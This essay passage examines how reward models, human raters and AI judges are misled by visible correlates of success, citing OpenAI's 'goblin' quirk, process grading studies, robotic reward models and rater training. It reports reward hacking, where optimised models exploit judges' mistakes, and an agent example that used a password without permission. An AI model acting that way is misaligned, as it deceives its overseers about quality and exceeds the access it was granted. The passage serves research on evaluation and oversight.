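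The goblin case shows how much detection can depend on a fault being conspicuous. Users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar in conversation, which led OpenAI to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that, unlike many faults, the problem hadn't shown up as a drop in an evaluation score.

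People notice when an answer about software mentions goblins, and a word search can count the mentions. A slight tendency to overstate certainty would be much harder to spot and might matter far more. OpenAI's investigation went beyond the words people had reported and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, so following up one fault can uncover others with the same cause. But this was a quirk of style, so we can't infer from it how often more serious misconduct escapes notice.

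*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 verifiable public incidents and classed 53% as silent, meaning that they were found through audits, complaints or manual review rather than automatic alarms. This suggests that an alarm log alone would be a poor source of examples. The sample can't show what share of all failures is silent, because it omits failures that nobody has found and many that an alarm caught before they became public. Bajaj also uses "AI system" loosely enough to include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software.

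### When checks and fresh labels limit the damage

Developers don't have to rely on one group of raters who learned from one set of examples. They can check some work directly, use different evaluators, and have people relabel the outputs as the model changes. Under certain conditions, each of these can prevent a bad example from leading to a bad model.

Direct checks work best when they cover what matters. A program's tests give the same result whether its comments are confident or hesitant. In the shopkeeper's case, an access log can show that the agent used a password without permission, even though every price is now correct. The run would pass a test that checks only the prices. For open-ended advice, there may be nothing to check until much later.

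Combining several evaluators helps if their errors differ. In the best-of-100 example, an evaluator with b = 2 chose an answer with a quality of 1.12. If developers average the scores of four evaluators that each favour a different, independent correlate just as strongly, the quality rises to 1.77, and with sixteen it rises to 2.24. If all sixteen favour the same correlate, it stays at 1.12. Hiring evaluators from several firms, or adding several AI judges, therefore achieves little if the evaluators all studied the same exemplars or learned from the same preference data.

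Relabelling lets people see what the reward model has encouraged. This can work well when optimisation increases a feature without the quality that used to accompany it. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people tended to dislike the added jargon and vagueness that the reward models favoured, so fresh human labels would probably have discouraged those features. But raters who still believe that long answers are good will approve of the longer answers that their earlier choices produced.

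Asking raters to confirm their own choices is a poor substitute for fresh labels. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to report 91% of the swaps, and some justified the choice with details from the rejected answer.

A small set of labels from a trusted source can be more useful. With a reward model known to be clean for comparison, Wu could reliably detect that 20% of another model's training labels had been swapped. This approach requires some confidence in the trusted labels, which raters who learned from the same exemplars can't provide.

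Once developers know which feature is causing the problem, they can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction that prevents training from increasing how often a model agrees with false beliefs. They didn't test it by training a model, though they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced agreement. The method needs a reliable detector for the feature, and an optimised model may exploit the detector's mistakes.

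These corrections also have to be made in time. OpenAI eventually filtered creature words out of its training data and removed the reward that favoured goblins, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, the company's programming tool, and OpenAI had to add an instruction telling the model to avoid goblins.

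## The view that results should be hidden and failures added, and how far tests support it

A developer who finds a bias after training has to filter data, retrain models or add a patch, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Supporters of the third position would rather repair the examples. They accept that examples selected for their success can mislead, but blame how trainers choose and present them. In the opening case, a rater learned from ten long, confident answers whose code had worked. A trainer who took this view would have an expert grade the answers and identify the sound steps without knowing whether the code worked. The trainer would also add long, confident answers with faulty code, and have raters practise until they applied the same standard.

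### Hiding the result

If people can't disregard a result even when they try, the simplest remedy is to hide it from them. The Dutch emergency doctors who weren't told the outcome judged the poor chest pain care more harshly than those who were told that the patient had done well.

In a larger test, of scientific peer review, Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) sent an invented manuscript to more than 200 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals (*Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*). The treatment worked in half the copies and made no difference in the rest, but the methods and planted errors were the same in both versions. Reviewers recommended publishing the positive version 97% of the time and the no-difference version 80% of the time. Those who read the positive version also scored the same methods higher (8.24 against 7.53 out of 10) and found fewer than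 half as many of the planted errors (0.41 against 0.85 on average).

A journal may have good reason to prefer a positive finding, so the difference in recommendations could be partly legitimate. The difference in errors found is harder to justify, and it supports the earlier worry that raters check work less carefully when they know it succeeded. But every reviewer saw some result, so the study can't show how many errors reviewers would have found without seeing one.

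Hiding results also has a drawback, because a crash can reveal a bug that the rater missed. A trainer can avoid most of this problem by having the rater record a grade before learning the result, then allowing the rater to revise it with a reason. If the rater lowers the program's grade and points to the line that caused the crash, the result revealed something about quality. If the rater marks down the advice about the till because the one-in-fifty loss happened, and names no new fault, the change is probably outcome bias.

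Hiding results from raters doesn't undo the selection of examples by result, though. In the earlier example of a trainer who kept the top 1% of results, luck accounted for about four fifths of the chosen examples' lead over the average answer, and it still would if the trainer then deleted the results. To fix that, the trainer has to choose examples by grades from people who didn't know the results.

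### Grading the steps

A trainer who hides the result has to grade something else, and the usual proposal is to grade the process. In mathematics, this means marking each step of a solution. One common method has a model estimate the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies the estimates:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If a model gives each step of a five-step solution a 95% chance of being right, the solution's score is the product of those probabilities, 0.77. If one of the steps cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and the model gives that step a 10% chance, the score falls to 0.08, even though the final answer is correct.

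Two early studies made this approach popular. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that grading only final answers led to about as many correct answers on school-level problems as grading steps, but that sound reasoning required grading steps or using a reward model that imitated such grading. Their best methods reduced the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When reward models picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem, the one trained on steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the one trained on final answers 72.4%. The two models had different training data, but training on steps also did better in a smaller comparison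 with matched data.

The approach then lost some support. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely with rewards for correct final answers. Its report listed process reward models among the attempts that had not worked well, because the start and end of a step are hard to define, steps are hard to judge automatically, and the model in training can easily exploit the judge's mistakes.

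The more recent *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained with rewards for both its process and its outcome. Removing the process reward made the model worse on every benchmark tested. But when the model could earn that reward even after reaching the wrong outcome, its progress stalled or reversed later in training. This suggests that the outcome was a useful check on reasoning that looked good but was wrong. The paper therefore supports grading the process, but not ignoring results altogether.

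### When visible effort distorts the grade

Evaluators who grade the process see a different irrelevant fact, how much work went into the answer. In *The input bias*, Chinander and Schweitzer (2003) showed 83 people two recorded talks about new technologies. The researchers told them that one speaker had prepared for 8 hours and 34 minutes and the other for 37 minutes, and randomly varied which speaker was which. Viewers rated the talk on electronic ink 7.11 out of 10 when they thought the speaker had prepared for longer and 5.86 when they thought the speaker had prepared for less time. For the talk on optical switches, the ratings were 7.38 and 6.62. These gaps are about 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations.

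Most viewers (77%) said that preparation time shouldn't influence their ratings. Their ratings of the first talk still differed by about a point and a half, but the difference for the second talk was not statistically significant.

One explanation is that viewers who expected a well-prepared talk noticed its good points. Chinander and Schweitzer tested this by telling 63 other students about the preparation only after they had watched the electronic ink talk. The gap was just as large, at 7.65 against 6.21, so expectations during the talk can't be the whole explanation. The effect also appeared when people tasted two kinds of fudge, as they tended to favour the one supposedly made with expensive machinery.

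In a test with 160 people, the supposed cost of the machinery biased people's choice between two sweetened iced teas, but it made no significant difference when the researchers made both taste awful by adding salt and lime juice. If the same is true of AI output, visible effort will do little to raise the grades of obviously bad work and more to inflate the grades of work that already looks good, which includes most exemplars.

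A rater who grades an AI system's process may see many signs of effort, such as pages of reasoning, dozens of searches and a note that the model worked for ten minutes. Chinander and Schweitzer recommend that, for important decisions, people judge the output without knowing what went into it. This conflicts only partly with the advice to grade the process, because their participants knew how much work the speaker had done but not how good that work was. A rater can check whether each step follows from the last without knowing how long the model took. A trainer can therefore show the steps but hide the time, the cost and the number of attempts.

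Grading the process works only if the rater can check the steps. A rater who can't follow a proof may give it credit for being long, which replaces one visible correlate of quality, the outcome, with another, length. Chinander and Schweitzer suspect, but didn't test, that asking people to justify their ratings could make this worse, because effort is an easy reason to give.

### When the criteria come from past successes

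A trainer who writes the criteria for a good process after reading ten successful answers may reward whatever those answers had in common. Hiding the results from raters won't prevent this.

This has already happened in robotics. A robotic reward model watches a video of a robot and scores how well the task is going. Developers train many of these models on successful demonstrations, where time is a convenient substitute for progress. One model, ReWiND, learns that frame t of a successful video with T frames should score

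t / T,

so the halfway frame scores 0.5 and the last frame scores 1. It also learns to give zero to artificially altered versions of the videos. The rule works for successes, because a robot that is going to finish has usually done more of the job by the later frames. In a failure, time passes but the job may not advance.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three such models on videos from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites compare robots on real tasks. The models ranked pairs of runs the same way as the human evaluators 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, and 52% to 62% of the time for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In a video from the team's own laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising.

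Liang, Lin and colleagues' *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026) found the same weakness in tests of 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. In runs where progress was lost or the task remained unfinished, nearly two thirds of the evaluators usually gave scores that tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. A common test of these models can't detect the problem, because it only checks whether later frames of a successful video get higher scores. A control that used only elapsed time got a perfect score on that test, beating every evaluator, but detected none of the moments when progress was lost. In this case, past successes had shaped both the training labels and the test.

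Criteria for AI answers could go wrong in the same way. "Explains each step before giving the code" may describe every successful answer and most of the failures too. A trainer can check by applying each criterion to known failures. If failures meet it as often as successes do, it can't help a rater tell them apart. Criteria that come from the task itself, such as whether the agent had permission to edit the database, are less prone to this problem because nobody inferred them from successful answers only.

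### Adding failures that look like successes

Matched failures are the most useful kind for checking criteria, and Bharadwaj and colleagues created some for reward models. They took pairs of answers that both lacked a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it. The original winner remained the winner, so each new pair contained a worse answer with the feature and a better one without it. The team then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, mixed with some ordinary comparisons to keep the models from drifting.

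Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. Models and people also chose the version with more of a feature at more similar rates, with the average gap falling from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so the fix did no obvious damage elsewhere.

Results varied widely around this average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before the repair, the models had chosen lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training them against these features moved them away from people's choices.

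In the original data, when only one answer in a pair had list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. In 1,000 such pairs, that is 655 wins and 345 losses, so adding 310 pairs in which the list loses would make wins and losses equal. Adding more would teach the model that lists are bad. Even 310 would be too many if readers find lists helpful, as people in the experiment did. A safer set of examples would include good and bad answers both with and without the feature, in proportions that reflect how much the feature is worth.

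Another limit is that trainers can write matched failures only for visible correlates they already suspect, as the team did with jargon. This is a reason to collect real failures as well.

### Artificial and real failures in robotics

Robotics researchers have tried both real and artificial failures, because real ones are scarce. Every attempt takes time and hardware, accidents are dangerous, and many public datasets leave failures out. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) therefore made failures out of successes by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot correctly moving a cup to a plate, for example, might be relabelled as a failed attempt to move it to the sink. They also cut videos short to create partly finished tasks. Their two reward models ranked first and fourth of 22 on a benchmark that people had checked. A model trained without the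 artificial failures didn't generalise well, and real failures alone weren't enough to replace them.

But a model trained on artificial failures learns only the differences that the developer built into them. Liang and colleagues point out that playing a video backwards teaches a model to lower its score when motion reverses, whereas a robot that drops something does so with time running forwards. Changing the instruction teaches the model to detect the wrong task, but may not teach it to detect the right object in the wrong place. In Liang and colleagues' tests, for example, RoboReward was among the best evaluators at separating successful runs from failed ones, but it responded to fewer losses of progress than any other.

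Training on real failures helps with this, but only partly. VLAC-Cut, a model whose training included failures, setbacks and recoveries, was the best of the specialised single-camera models at detecting lost progress. It still missed most cases in which a robot completed something and then undid it. It also gave full credit to half of the failed runs in which the robot moved without achieving anything or broke a condition of the task. Liang and colleagues treat learning from real failures as an open problem. Adding more failures may not be enough if the labels don't identify what went wrong, so they suggest separate labels for failed attempts, drops, wrong destinations and lost achievements. An improved model should catch more failures of each kind without raising more false alarms when the robot is doing well.

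Tian and colleagues added failures to the prompt of a reward model based on GPT-5, which is similar to giving an AI judge examples. Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, but not on the hardest ones. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved only when the prompt also showed how the score should change from moment to moment during a failure, and the gain was then about 10%.

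This suggests that a trainer should show raters where an answer goes wrong, not just tell them that long answers are sometimes bad. But Tian and colleagues compared the failures with no examples, not with an equal number of successes, so part of the gain may come from seeing any example of the task. The model itself also produced the moment-by-moment scores. The team sampled ten sets and kept one that ranked the two runs as a person had.

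They also answer two objections. The first is that large models have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet. They reply that general exposure doesn't teach a model which robot behaviour a person would reject, and the poor results on tool use support this reply. The second is that the models fail because they can't feel force or touch. That can't fully explain the errors, because people judged the same videos well without feeling either.

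The scarcity of failures doesn't apply to chatbots, because bad text is plentiful and easy to produce, as Tian and colleagues note. Only matched failures may be scarce.

### The price of a stricter judge

Adding failures can also make an evaluator reject good work. Sun and colleagues trained a small open model to judge computer-use agents, using about 97,000 examples with a balance of successes and failures. After training, the model caught 86.0% of failed runs, up from 59.9%, but the share of successful runs it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%.

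Whether this is an improvement depends on how often agents succeed. On the benchmark, where 43% of runs had succeeded, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. If p is the share of runs that succeed and the other rates stay the same, the original model's error rate is

0.011p + 0.401(1 − p),

and the trained model's is

0.134p + 0.140(1 − p).

The two error rates are equal when p is about 0.68. If 95% of runs succeed, the original model is wrong about 3% of the time and the trained one about 13%. A developer may still prefer the trained model because it is stricter, and rewarding a false success can do more harm than discarding a true one. But a trainer who gives raters equal numbers of good and bad examples should tell them how common each is in the real work, or the raters may expect too many failures.

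The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the failures, because Sun and colleagues compared their model with the same model before training, not with one trained only on successes. Their training also had a second stage that targeted false successes.

### Training raters to a shared standard

Even a good set of examples helps little if each rater draws a different lesson from it. Psychologists developed *frame-of-reference training* to prevent this among people who assess employees. Trainees learn what each criterion means, see examples of poor, average and good performance, practise rating, and hear how their scores compare with experts' scores. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis found that the training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations on average. An updated meta-analysis by Roch and colleagues in 2012 found a gain of 0.50.

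A gain of half a standard deviation would be well worth having. Frame-of-reference training has the longest record of any of these remedies, and it already uses examples from the whole range of performance. However, "accuracy" in this research usually means closeness to scores that experts agreed on, so raters who learn the experts' biases will also seem more accurate.

Writing out what each score means is a weaker treatment with mixed results. Clark and Rooney (2021), in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, asked experienced handlers and trainers to rate dogs that search for explosives. Sixteen rated dogs that search vehicles, and 11 rated dogs that search for buried devices. For each of 11 traits, they rated five short videos on a scale from 1 to 5. They then received a description of each point on the scale, such as "not distracted at all" for a 1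 on distraction, and rated five more.

Agreement improved for some traits, including motivation and independence. It didn't change for control, and it fell for distraction. Agreement on confidence rose among raters of vehicle-search dogs and fell among the other raters. Raters always used the descriptions second, and on different videos, so practice, tiredness or easier clips could explain some of these changes. The study measured whether raters agreed with one another, not whether they were right about the dogs, so it doesn't show that such descriptions make ratings more accurate. It does give a trainer reason to test new guidelines before relying on them.

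The same caution applies to AI judges. Sun and colleagues found that the best judges of computer-use agents agreed with each other well beyond chance, with a kappa of about 0.71, but tended to fail on the same difficult runs. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. On 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the whole pool was right, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

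Agreement among judges can still help in choosing training examples. Sun and colleagues kept a run only if several strong judges, working from different numbers of screenshots, were almost unanimous. The model trained on those labels did better when measured against human verdicts. A trainer could similarly discard examples on which judges disagree, then have people check a sample of the rest for mistakes all the judges share.

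### An experiment that would test the repairs

No published experiment appears to have trained some raters of AI output on successes alone and others on a mix of successes and failures, then tested both groups on new work of known quality. The closest study is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which tested how first impressions affect people who check an AI system's work. It asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the remaining seven.

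This is mildly reassuring, because a run of early successes didn't make people careless. But the three figures were part of the task, not graded examples. Nobody told participants which figures were correct, and everyone had already seen one good and one bad example in the tutorial. The task also had a definite right answer that people could look up in a table. The result is therefore weak evidence about raters who learn what quality means from ten excellent answers.

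A direct experiment could use short programs, because researchers can establish their quality by testing them thoroughly. Each rater would study ten examples with expert comments, in one of four randomly assigned versions.

| Exemplars | Results hidden | Results shown |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | Ten programs that worked for the user, with comments by experts who didn't know this | The same ten programs with their results, and comments by experts who knew them |
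| Successes and matched failures | Five programs that worked and five similar-looking ones that failed, with comments by experts who didn't know which were which | The same ten programs with their results, and comments by experts who knew them |

One or two of the successful programs should contain a fault that the user's input never triggered. Experts who know that a program worked may overlook its fault, as the journal reviewers did, and the experiment should capture that effect. Every version has ten exemplars, so that no group of raters gets more practice than another.

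All the raters would then judge the same forty new programs as sound or faulty, without seeing any results. Half of the sound programs and half of the faulty ones would come with long, confident explanations, and the rest with short, hesitant ones, so a rater who judged only by the explanation would be right half the time. The team would compare accuracy on all forty programs, because a rater who had learned to distrust long explanations would do well on the faulty programs that had them and badly on the sound ones. It would also measure how much more often each group called a program sound when the explanation was long. It should measure agreement between raters separately.

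Each position leads to a different prediction. If the critics are right, raters who saw only successes will trust long explanations too much. If the defenders are right, showing results will make raters more accurate, because the experts will have used those results to find real faults. If the third position is right, raters who studied matched failures with the results hidden will do best. To test whether the training also reduces outcome bias, the team could end by asking raters to grade the advice to update the shopkeeper's till, with the one-in-fifty risk stated. Half of each group would read that the data survived, and the other half that it was lost.

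The experiment would be practical to run. If raters' accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, about 150 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two kinds of exemplars. The team would need about 600 to detect whether adding failures raises accuracy by five points more when results are hidden than when they are shown. It should also prepare many different sets of ten exemplars, because if everyone in a group studied the same ten, one unusually clear example could cause a difference between groups.

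The same materials would work for AI judges, with the exemplars in the prompt. Each judge could take all four versions, since nothing would carry over from one to the next, and the team could repeat the test with hundreds of exemplar sets. But a result for AI judges wouldn't show how people would respond, because the newest judges already tend to penalise padding, while a person who has just studied ten long answers might not.
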